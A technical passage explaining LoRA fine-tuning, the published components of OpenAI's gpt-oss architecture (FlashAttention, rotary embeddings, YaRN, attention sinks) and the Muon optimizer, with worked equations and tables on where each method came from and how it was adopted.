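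Four bits allow just 16 values, so the choice of values matters. Pretrained weights usually follow a bell curve around zero, and the researchers spaced the values so that about equal numbers of weights would be assigned to each. They also compressed the scaling constants this format needs, which saved another 0.37 bits per weight, or about three gigabytes in a model with 65 billion parameters. The software moves optimizer data from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory during brief peaks in memory use.

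Together these steps cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on a single GPU. The resulting chatbot, Guanaco, took 24 hours to train and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a benchmark judged by GPT-4. Dettmers and colleagues warned that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy, so the memory result is better established. They also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only with adapters on all the linear layers, rather than on two attention matrices per layer as in the original practice.

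### How far outside LoRA came from

*LoRA* lists Microsoft as the affiliation of all eight authors, so the method counts as coming from outside OpenAI, even though the two companies were partners. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and analysed its individual weight matrices, although OpenAI had not released the weights. A university group without such a partnership could have invented LoRA but not tested it on GPT-3.

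Azure is even harder to classify because it fine-tunes OpenAI's models with LoRA, which Microsoft's own researchers developed. Apple and Thinking Machines are simpler cases, since LoRA came from outside both companies.

### Documented uses

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide for Azure customers, states that the company uses LoRA. A version from May 2026 lists GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview, alongside open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and others. Depending on the model, the guide offers supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning. Its sentence about LoRA mentions only the supervised phase, so it is unclear whether the other two methods also use LoRA. The guide also describes LoRA loosely, as approximating the original matrix with a lower-rank one, whereas LoRA leaves that matrix unchanged and adds a low-rank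 update.

It is hard to say when Azure began using LoRA. A Microsoft moderator told a customer on 30 May 2024 that the Azure OpenAI service used it (santoshkc, 2024, *What fine tune method is used under the fine-tune API for gpt-3.5 in Azure OpenAI?*). The first recorded use is therefore just under three years after LoRA's publication. This is not evidence of how OpenAI fine-tunes models for customers on its own platform.

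Apple has used adapters in Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its devices. In its 2024 overview of the underlying models, Apple explains how it fine-tuned adapters for particular user needs. According to Apple's figures, which dgcnz reproduces in *Introducing Apple’s On Device and Server Foundation Models*, the on-device model has about three billion parameters, and a rank-16 adapter for it typically takes tens of megabytes. The phone can load an adapter for the current task, keep it in memory temporarily and swap it for another. This suits a device whose memory could not hold several complete models.

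Apple also let app developers train adapters, with a toolkit tied to a specific version of the system model, and developers had to retrain their adapters whenever Apple updated the model. The company's guide, as Crosley quotes it, names LoRA as the method. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked for a toolkit for the OS 27 generation and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters starting with that release. The exchange was about app developers' adapters, so it does not settle whether Apple's own features still use adapters. Apple's small on-device model is not a frontier model.

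Thinking Machines built a business around the method. Its service Tinker lets customers fine-tune open-weight models without managing the computers. The Decoder reported that LoRA allowed several customers' training runs to share the same hardware. Tinker offered Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models at launch, and became generally available in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling, and made it available on Tinker. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) described the company as focused on customisation instead of beating OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

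### Comparisons with full fine-tuning

Early papers reported that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning, but mostly on easy tasks. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on harder tasks in programming and mathematics, using Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text from each subject. For instruction tuning, they made several passes through question-and-answer sets of about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. They tried LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and searched for a good learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

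| Training | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | HumanEval | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | GSM8K | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Code, instruction tuning | HumanEval | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | GSM8K | 64.2% | 63.4% |

HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In continued pretraining on code, LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning after four billion. In instruction tuning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at a high rank, but the ranks most people used were not always enough. After four passes through the code data, LoRA scored 35.8% on HumanEval at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64.

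LoRA preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning did. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by averaging scores on three tests of common sense and general knowledge. After continued pretraining on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the LoRA model 61.7%. After continued pretraining on mathematics, there was almost no difference. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods had fitted the new data equally well, though it could forget more at high learning rates.

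Thinking Machines returned to the question in September 2025, with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as the named author. The team varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tuned the learning rate separately for each setup. They measured the loss, the model's error in predicting the training text, rather than benchmark scores. On small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA matched full fine-tuning when two conditions were met.

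1. The adapters cover all layers, especially the feed-forward (MLP) layers, where most of the weights are. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse even with the same number of trainable parameters.
2. The adapter has enough capacity for the dataset. With too much data, learning slows down, and it does so earlier at lower ranks.

The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so anyone who reused the full fine-tuning rate would have underrated LoRA. In some settings, large batches, in which the model processes many examples before each update, also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising LoRA's rank didn't fix this.

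These results are compatible with most of the 2024 findings. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives a rule of thumb from Tinker's documentation that an adapter should have at least as many parameters as the training data has completion tokens (the tokens in the answers). Continued pretraining far exceeded this limit, since its 20 billion tokens were more than thirty times the roughly 640 million parameters of a rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama 2 7B. The code instruction data was within the limit, with 73 million tokens for the roughly 160 million parameters of a rank-64 adapter, yet LoRA trailed there too. Evidently, either the rule is rough or the loss doesn't capture differences that appear when a model has to write working programs.

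Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, found a similar pattern in a test on clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, ranks of 8 and above performed about as well as full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 started to do worse.

### Reinforcement learning with very small adapters

Thinking Machines Lab found that in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, an adapter of rank 1 learned as well as full fine-tuning. It could do so because this kind of reinforcement learning gives the model very little information. In supervised training, the model learns from every token of the example answer, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single right-or-wrong reward, worth about one bit. The team trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B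 has about three million parameters, enough to store that much information.

The same estimate gives 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines predicted that LoRA could reproduce that result. Its own largest reinforcement learning runs used a model with eight billion parameters and cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, so the prediction remains an extrapolation.

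Later work mostly supports the claim that small adapters are enough. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a project that substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a variant called TinyLoRA, which can reduce the whole update to a single trainable number. The structure of the frozen weights and some random matrices determine almost everything about the update in advance, and training sets only how strongly to apply it.

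In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov (2026) found that LoRA was broadly stable at low ranks in reinforcement learning on eight-billion-parameter models, but failed abruptly as the rank rose. Two variants that structure the update differently, DoRA and QuanTA, remained competitive with full fine-tuning while changing less than 0.6% of the parameters. They also worked over a wider range of training settings. Some of LoRA's failures may therefore depend on the settings, but a developer still can't simply choose a high rank to be safe.

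### Customers' models and the developer's own

LoRA is of little use for ordinary pretraining because the weights start out random, so there is nothing worth freezing yet, and the model has to learn from trillions of tokens. The survey describes the method as applicable even to initial pretraining, but that claim is about research rather than any released frontier model.

Main post-training is a less obvious case. Inkling's reinforcement learning used more than 30 million attempts, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical notes on new models. If each attempt supplies one bit of information, that is more than 30 million bits. Thinking Machines cites research suggesting that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so a rank-8 adapter on a model with only eight billion parameters could hold around 48 million bits. The number of attempts doesn't show which weights the company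 trained, but if it trained all of them, the reason probably wasn't that an adapter had too little capacity.

Economics is a more likely reason. A company that customises models for thousands of clients has to store and serve thousands of versions, and LoRA makes each one very small. A developer's main model is a single version that all its users share, so the developer gains almost nothing from small files. LoRA would save some computing. Thinking Machines Lab calculated that it needs slightly more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning per training pass, because it skips calculating updates to the large matrices. But in reinforcement learning the model must also generate all its attempts, and LoRA doesn't reduce the computing needed for that. The developer would have to weigh this partial saving against the trouble with large batches and the risk that a poorly chosen rank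 makes the model worse for everyone.

Microsoft's guide, Apple's adapters and Tinker are not evidence that any frontier developer has used LoRA in its own main post-training. A developer could do so without disclosing it, since merging an adapter into a weight matrix doesn't change the matrix's shape.

If a developer publishes the weights of both the base model and the finished one, outsiders can look for traces of LoRA by subtracting one set of weights from the other and examining the rank of the difference. Biderman and colleagues did this with their own models and found that full fine-tuning produced changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. A low-rank difference in a released model would therefore be good evidence of LoRA, but a high-rank difference would be harder to interpret, because the developer might have merged several adapters one after another.

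## Outside components in OpenAI's gpt-oss models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes their architecture and cites publications for most of its parts, only a few of which originated at OpenAI.

### What the models are made of

Both models are Transformers, with 36 layers in the larger one and 24 in the smaller. In each layer, a mixture-of-experts block follows the attention step and processes each token separately. A small router sends each token to four of the block's experts, which are separate sub-networks. The larger model has 128 experts per layer and uses 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for any one token.

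| Component | What it does | Origin | Form in gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square normalisation | keeps numbers at a steady scale between blocks | universities of Edinburgh and Zurich, 2019 | before every attention and expert block |
| SwiGLU | supplies the nonlinear step inside each expert | Google, 2020 | with clamping and an added residual connection |
| Alternating windows | limit every second attention layer to nearby tokens | OpenAI, 2019 | window of 128 tokens |
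| Grouped-query attention | lets several queries share keys and values | Google, 2023 | 64 query heads, 8 key-value heads |
| Rotary position embeddings | encode word order | Zhuiyi Technology, 2021 | base of 150,000 |
| YaRN | extends rotary embeddings to longer texts | Nous Research and others, 2023 | from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens |
| Attention sinks | absorb attention that has no useful target | MIT and others, 2023 | one learned number per head |
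| FlashAttention | computes attention with less memory traffic | Stanford and others, 2022 | used in training |
| MXFP4 | stores weights in about four bits | a group of chip and software companies, 2023 | expert weights only |

Two of the smaller entries greatly reduce the memory needed to run the models. While generating text, a model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory (the next part explains these terms). With eight sets of keys and values per layer, a full-length text takes about 4.8 gigabytes in the larger model's 18 unrestricted layers, at two bytes per number. With 64 sets, it would take about 39 gigabytes. MXFP4 reduces the expert weights, which are over 90% of the total, to 4.25 bits each, so the larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

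### Why ordinary attention is slow

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, May 2022) showed how to compute attention exactly while moving much less data. Four of the five researchers were at Stanford University.

For attention, the model derives a query, a key and a value from every token, each a short list of numbers. It multiplies a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can see, which gives one score for each of them. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. For a text of $N$ tokens, with queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices of width $d$:

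$$S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad P = \text{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV$$

$S$ and $P$ have a row and a column for every token. At 8,192 tokens, each has about 67 million entries, or 134 megabytes at two bytes per entry. Each attention head, a copy of the mechanism with its own queries, has its own $S$ and $P$, and gpt-oss has 64 heads per layer. $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$ together take only about four megabytes per head.

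A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. The A100, the Nvidia GPU that Dao and colleagues used, can move 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second to and from its main memory. Its on-chip memory is about ten times faster, but each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of it. An ordinary program writes $S$ to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes $P$ and reads it back. At 8,192 tokens this moves about 537 megabytes per head, which takes at least 0.27 milliseconds. The matrix multiplications would take about 0.055 milliseconds at the chip's top speed, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

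Earlier researchers had tried to reduce arithmetic by approximating attention. Many of their methods were no faster in practice and were never widely adopted. Dao and colleagues thought this was mainly because the researchers had counted operations and ignored memory traffic.

### The softmax, block by block

FlashAttention loads a small block of keys and values at a time, does all three steps on the chip, and never stores the full $S$ or $P$. The softmax makes this difficult because each weight is the exponential of one score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all scores in its row, and the program can't finish computing that sum until it reaches the last block.

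The solution is to keep three running quantities for each query: the largest score so far, $m$; the sum of exponentials, $\ell$; and a weighted sum of values, $a$. When a block arrives with scores $s_j$ and values $v_j$, the program updates all three:

$$m' = \max\big(m, \max_j s_j\big)$$

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad a' = e^{m-m'}a + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}v_j$$

After the last block, the output is $a/\ell$. The 2022 algorithm divides after every block, which gives the same answer. Programs subtract the largest score because the exponential of a large number can be too large for the computer to represent. The subtraction scales $a$ and $\ell$ by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

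Suppose a row has scores 1, 3, 2 and 4 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40, split into two blocks of two. After the first block, $m = 3$, $\ell = e^{-2} + 1 = 1.135$ and $a = 21.35$. The second block raises the maximum to 4, so the program multiplies both old sums by $e^{-1} = 0.368$ before adding the new terms. That gives $\ell = 1.553$, $a = 51.92$ and an output of 33.43. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives the same output.

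The two always agree because $e^{m-m'} \cdot e^{s-m} = e^{s-m'}$. Each correction rescales the old terms to the new maximum, so after every block the sums equal those from a single pass over the same scores. The method is exact, though a computer may round at different points and get slightly different last digits.

Training also requires gradients, which determine how to adjust each weight, and calculating them requires $P$ again. FlashAttention keeps only the final maximum and sum for each row and recomputes $P$ in blocks. This adds arithmetic but still saves time, as Dao and colleagues measured with GPT-2 medium on texts of 1,024 tokens:

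| | Ordinary attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billions of operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main memory traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Whole training runs sped up less, since attention is only part of the work. On eight A100s, GPT-2 small trained in 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 days using Nvidia's Megatron-LM and 9.5 using Hugging Face's code. All three reached a perplexity of 18.2 (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better). Training BERT, an older Google model, was only 15% faster than with code Nvidia had tuned for a speed record. The time saved could also be used to train on longer texts. GPT-2 small trained on 4,096 tokens at a time in 3.6 days, still faster than Megatron-LM with 1,024, and its perplexity fell to 17.5.

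With FlashAttention, the arithmetic in attention still grows quadratically, so a text twice as long takes four times as many operations. This growth is the main reason for trying to replace attention. In the 2022 tests, some of the approximate methods were faster than FlashAttention beyond about 1,000 tokens. But FlashAttention is a true drop-in method, so a developer who switches to it gets the same model sooner and can switch back without retraining.

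### Into PyTorch, and on to new chips

Dao and colleagues wrote that their two main techniques, working in blocks and recomputing, were well established. They built their program on Nvidia's attention code and released the program as open source. PyTorch, the framework many developers use to train models, included a version of it in its 2.0 release in March 2023.

By late 2023 researchers were choosing other components partly for their compatibility with FlashAttention. *YAYI 2* (2023), which describes a multilingual open model, chose rotary position embeddings over an alternative because they worked better with FlashAttention-2 and a similar library. *YaRN* left one competing method out of its comparison partly because that method didn't yet work with FlashAttention-2.

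FlashAttention-2 (2023) also divides the work along the length of the text, which keeps more of the chip busy. FlashAttention-3, written for Nvidia's H100 generation, overlaps different kinds of work and supports 8-bit numbers. PyTorch's developers explain that it did not run on the next generation, Blackwell, because Nvidia had replaced the matrix instructions it relied on. The 2022 paper had warned that such programs might not work on other GPU designs.

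Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues rewrote the method for Blackwell in *FlashAttention-4* (March 2026). The B200 chip multiplies matrices about twice as fast as the H100 but computes exponentials no faster. They calculated that the multiplications and the exponentials for a typical block now each take 1,024 clock cycles. They therefore compute some exponentials with a polynomial on other parts of the chip, and ordinary 16-bit rounding hides the added error. They also skip the correction by $e^{m-m'}$ when it isn't needed. The program reaches 71% of the chip's theoretical speed and is up to 1.3 times as fast as the version of Nvidia's library they tested.

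Other groups have built on FlashAttention-4. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, report an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 on its own benchmark. For attention without a causal mask, they replace the running maximum with a fixed number, so the old sums never need correcting. With the mask, which language models need to keep later tokens from influencing earlier ones, their forward pass was 1.5% slower. *FLAMIA* (2026), from Yandex's research group, starts from a 4-bit variant of the same program, which gives up some numerical precision for speed.

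FlashAttention also shows how a frontier developer can help develop a method that began elsewhere. The 2022 method came from outside Meta, but the 2026 version is joint work, since Hoehnerbach is at Meta and Dao is now at Princeton and the company Together AI.

OpenAI reports that it trained gpt-oss on H100s with PyTorch and used FlashAttention to save memory and time. It does not specify a version or say whether it ran Dao's code or wrote its own. OpenAI's statement is the only evidence that it used FlashAttention for these models.

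### Rotary position embeddings

The scores in $S$ depend on the tokens but not on their positions, so a Transformer needs another source of information about word order. GPT-2 and GPT-3 add a learned list of numbers for each position. In April 2021, Jianlin Su and five colleagues proposed rotating the queries and keys instead. All six worked at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology, according to Modular's *Rotary Position Embedding (RoPE)* (2024).

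The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It turns the point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query is at position $m$, the key is at position $n$, and the angle between them before rotation is $\varphi$, the pair contributes

$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi + (m-n)\theta\big)$$

to the score. Only the distance $m-n$ appears, so a word three tokens back has the same effect at the start of a book as in its last chapter. The method has no parameters to train. It also acts on the queries and keys before the scores exist, so FlashAttention needs no changes to work with it.

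Each pair turns at its own speed, $\theta_i = b^{-2i/d}$, where $i$ counts the pairs from zero. Su and colleagues set the base $b$ to 10,000. In a copy of the gpt-oss configuration hosted by OneThingAI, the base is 150,000. With heads of width 64, there are 32 pairs. The fastest makes a full turn about every six tokens, and the slowest would need about 649,000 tokens.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used rotary embeddings early. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (April 2022) describes the group's 20-billion-parameter model, which largely copies GPT-3's design but uses rotary embeddings because they had worked well in earlier models. Google used them in PaLM the same month, and Meta used them in the first LLaMA models.

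### YaRN

A model with rotary embeddings usually fails on texts longer than those it trained on, because its slowly rotating pairs of dimensions reach angles that never occurred in training. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) presented a way to extend such a model to longer texts with little additional training. Peng and Quesnelle worked at Nous Research, an open-source AI group. A third author was at EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, and the fourth listed no affiliation.

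The simplest remedy, position interpolation, slows the rotation of every pair by the same factor. Halving the speed lets a model trained on 4,096 tokens read 8,192. But this also makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, and output quality began to fall at factors of around eight.

YaRN treats the pairs differently according to how many full turns, $r$, each makes within the original training length. A pair that turns many times has already passed through every angle, so it encodes only relative distance, and YaRN leaves it alone. A pair that never completes a turn would meet new angles, so YaRN slows it by the full factor $s$. Pairs in between get a mixture:

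$$\theta_i' = (1-\gamma_i)\,\frac{\theta_i}{s} + \gamma_i\,\theta_i$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is 0 for pairs with $r$ below 1, rises steadily as $r$ goes from 1 to 32, and is 1 for pairs with $r$ above 32. In gpt-oss, the original length is 4,096 tokens and $s$ is 32, so the extended length is 131,072 tokens. At these settings, the nine fastest pairs keep their original speed, the 14 slowest turn at 1/32 of their original speed, and the nine in the middle are slowed by amounts in between.

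YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, using a formula the researchers found by experiment. For a factor of 32, the formula gives about 1.81, which makes the softmax concentrate more on the highest scores. A program can apply the constant by scaling the rotated queries and keys, without changing the attention code.

Peng and colleagues extended the context windows of Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first trained the models for 400 steps at an extension factor of 16, using about 1.7 billion tokens, equal to less than 0.1% of the original pretraining data. They then trained for another 200 steps at a factor of 32. The training texts in both stages were 64,000 tokens long, but the final models also worked on texts of 128,000 tokens.

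OpenAI's settings match that last experiment almost exactly. Llama 2 also had an original context length of 4,096 tokens, the factor was also 32, and the researchers recommended the same two thresholds for Llama models. A configuration on Hugging Face with the larger model's layer and expert counts contains the same values. OpenAI's rotary settings differ from the experiment's mainly in their higher base. OpenAI describes the extension as applying to the unrestricted layers, since a layer with a 128-token window cannot attend to distant tokens. According to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 divides its layers similarly, using YaRN with a factor of eight in the full-attention layers and plain rotary embeddings in the rest.

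During 2023, Peng and Quesnelle posted early versions of some of YaRN's methods online under pseudonyms, including one on Reddit. By the time they wrote the YaRN paper, Alibaba's Qwen 7B used one of these methods and Meta's Code Llama used another. Meta called its version "adjusted base frequency", so it may have arrived at the idea independently.

### Attention sinks

Softmax weights always add up to one, so an attention head must assign weight to some tokens even when none are relevant. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models put much of this weight on the first few tokens of the text, whatever they are, and called these tokens attention sinks. Xiao was at MIT, and his co-authors were at MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia.

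Xiao and colleagues discovered the effect when a method of saving memory on long texts failed. The method keeps the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. When they applied it to Llama 2 13B with the latest 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity on a book rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position evidently mattered far more than their meaning. The researchers proposed that the model most easily learns to send unwanted attention to the first tokens because every later token can attend to them.

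A developer can also build a sink into the model. Xiao and colleagues pretrained three small models, one with the ordinary design and two that each tested a way of doing this. One way puts an extra learned token at the start of every text. The other, which Evan Miller had proposed in a blog post that July, adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that the weights can sum to less than one. The model with the extra token had a perplexity of 18.01 with that token as its only sink. The model with Miller's softmax still depended on several initial tokens, and had a perplexity of 19.90 when it could keep only one.

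OpenAI did something between the two. Each head $h$ in gpt-oss has a learned number $b_h$ in the denominator:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

When $b_h = 0$, this is Miller's formula. Unlike the extra token, it takes up no position in the text and adds nothing to the output.

If four tokens each have a score of −3 in an attention head, the ordinary softmax gives each of them 25% of the attention, although none of the scores is high. With $b_h = 0$ the four together get 17%, and with $b_h = 2$ they get less than 3%. The head then contributes almost nothing, which is probably right when none of the tokens is relevant to it.

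The short attention windows in some gpt-oss layers make the learned number more useful. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that the first token soon falls outside the window in these layers, so it can't serve as a sink there. OpenAI does not give this as a reason and says only that the learned number lets a head attend to no tokens. In the unrestricted layers, the same study measured some continuing attention to the first token, so the learned number has not entirely replaced the older kind of sink.

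This change was harder to fit into existing software than YaRN because it alters the softmax itself. Mathematically, FlashAttention would only need to add one more term to its running sum, but somebody has to write and tune the code. vLLM's *GPT OSS*, a guide to running the models with the vLLM serving program, describes an attention kernel optimised specifically for these sinks and windows. A university group proposing the same change would have had to hope that others did this work. OpenAI could write its own software, and its models were popular enough for others to adapt theirs.

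The attention sinks are the least certain of the four cases of adoption. NVIDIA's documentation describes the softmax in gpt-oss as novel, while OpenAI calls it "similar to" the two 2023 designs without naming them as the source.

### How long OpenAI took

Counting from each method's first publication to August 2025 gives the following upper limits for OpenAI.

| Method | First published | Recorded lag |
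|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | April 2021 | 52 months |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 39 months |
| YaRN | September 2023 | 23 months |
| Attention sinks | September 2023 | 23 months |

OpenAI disclosed all four methods on the same day, so the lags share an end date and differ only because the methods differ in age. YaRN's shorter lag does not show that OpenAI adopted it more readily than FlashAttention. It seems very unlikely that OpenAI ignored FlashAttention, a free and exact way to speed up training, for three years.

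These limits are loose, judging by other developers' disclosures. Google's PaLM used rotary embeddings 12 months after the paper that introduced them, less than a quarter of OpenAI's lag. Barnett's catalogue, which covers models from 2024, also includes FlashAttention.

The model card gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so OpenAI was presumably still pretraining the models after that, but the cutoff doesn't show when it first used any component. Release dates can also be misleading. The gpt-oss tokenizer extends one that OpenAI had already used in GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. If OpenAI had not mentioned this, an outsider might have dated the tokenizer to the release of gpt-oss in August 2025.

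### The closed models

OpenAI describes three links between gpt-oss and its closed models. Gpt-oss shares most of its tokenizer with them, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous material from the pretraining data, and it post-trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for o3. None of these links involves attention or any other part of the architecture in the table. OpenAI names only GPT-2 and GPT-3 as predecessors of the architecture, and GPT-3, the more recent, dates from 2020.

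GPT-4o and o3 may therefore use the same components, but OpenAI may also have built gpt-oss from public parts because publishing the weights would have revealed anything better. The release is also more than a year old, and OpenAI may have changed its designs since. The account of pretraining doesn't name the optimizer, so gpt-oss doesn't help establish whether OpenAI uses Muon.

OpenAI reports no comparisons with and without each component, so it is also unclear how much any of them helped. Still, in OpenAI's tests of coding and tool use, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, a commercial model the company had released that April. An architecture made almost entirely of published parts was evidently good enough for that, at least with OpenAI's data and post-training.

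## The Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that changes a model's weights during training. Unlike most of the components of gpt-oss, it does not become part of the finished model. Keller Jordan and six collaborators published the Muon optimizer in late 2024. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek have since used it to pretrain large open-weight models, in place of AdamW, which had been the standard optimizer for years.

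A better optimizer can save a lot of money by making pretraining cheaper. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining accounted for over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3.

### AdamW

At each training step the model predicts a batch of text, and the software calculates a gradient for every weight. The gradient is the rate at which the loss, or prediction error, would rise if that weight increased. The simplest optimizer multiplies each gradient by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. But gradients differ greatly in size, so a learning rate that suits one weight is too large or too small for another.

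AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight $w$, one of its gradient ($m$) and one of its squared gradient ($v$), and divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda w$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

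If one weight's gradient is always 10 and another's is always 0.001, the fraction is about 1 for both, so both weights move the same distance. If a gradient alternates between 1 and −1, $m$ stays near 0 while $v$ is 1, so the weight hardly moves.

Most of a model's weights are in matrices. AdamW doesn't use this structure and scales the update to each weight separately, whereas Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole.

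### How Muon works

When a matrix multiplies a list of numbers, it stretches some directions more than others. The matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches each one. If the update to a matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1, it changes the layer's response to one kind of input a hundred times as strongly as its response to another.

Jordan and his collaborators inspected the updates that AdamW and a simpler optimizer produced, and found that a few directions dominated nearly all of them. They suspected that the weak directions were also important for learning. Muon therefore gives every direction about the same strength. For a weight matrix $W$ with gradient $G$, each training step does three things:

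$$M \leftarrow \mu M + G, \qquad O = \text{NewtonSchulz}(M), \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, O$$

The first operation adds the new gradient to a running total, the momentum, in which older gradients fade because $\mu$ is 0.95. The second pushes all singular values of $M$ towards 1 and leaves the directions alone. The third applies the result. (In practice Muon uses a small refinement called Nesterov momentum, which counts the newest gradient a little more.)

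In the usual notation, $M = USV^\top$, where $S$ contains the singular values and $U$ and $V$ contain the directions. The ideal result is $UV^\top$. Calculating $U$ and $V$ directly would be far too slow, so Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. It first divides $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Then it repeats one formula five times:

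$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

Jordan's coefficients are $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. Substituting $X = USV^\top$ shows why this works. The inner copies of $U$ and $V$ cancel, and each singular value $s$ simply becomes $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. The example with 10 and 0.1 therefore needs only ordinary arithmetic:

| | Larger value | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|
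| After the division | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Step 1 | 0.70 | 0.034 |
| Step 2 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Step 3 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Step 4 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Step 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The ratio between the two values has fallen from 100 to 1, although both end at 0.70 rather than exactly 1. Jordan found that values from about 0.7 to 1.3 did not harm training. Accepting this error let him choose a large $a$, which multiplies very small singular values by about 3.4 at each step. With the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5, both values would eventually converge to 1, but after five steps the smaller one would have reached only 0.31.

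Muon handles only the matrices in the hidden layers. AdamW still trains the input and output layers and everything that isn't a matrix. Muon stores one running value per weight, half as many as AdamW. The extra arithmetic Muon adds, as a share of a training step, is at most five times the model's width divided by the number of tokens in a batch. For Llama 3 405B, that would be $5 \times 16{,}384 / 16{,}000{,}000$, or about 0.5%.

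The idea of equalising the singular values is older than Muon. One group used it for small networks in 2015. Another tried a similar method in 2022 that applied momentum after the equalising step instead of before it, and found that a well-tuned standard optimizer did better. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, two of Jordan's collaborators, had shown that a simplified form of the 2018 optimizer Shampoo produces the same kind of update, and had recommended calculating it with the Newton-Schulz formula.

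### The speed contest

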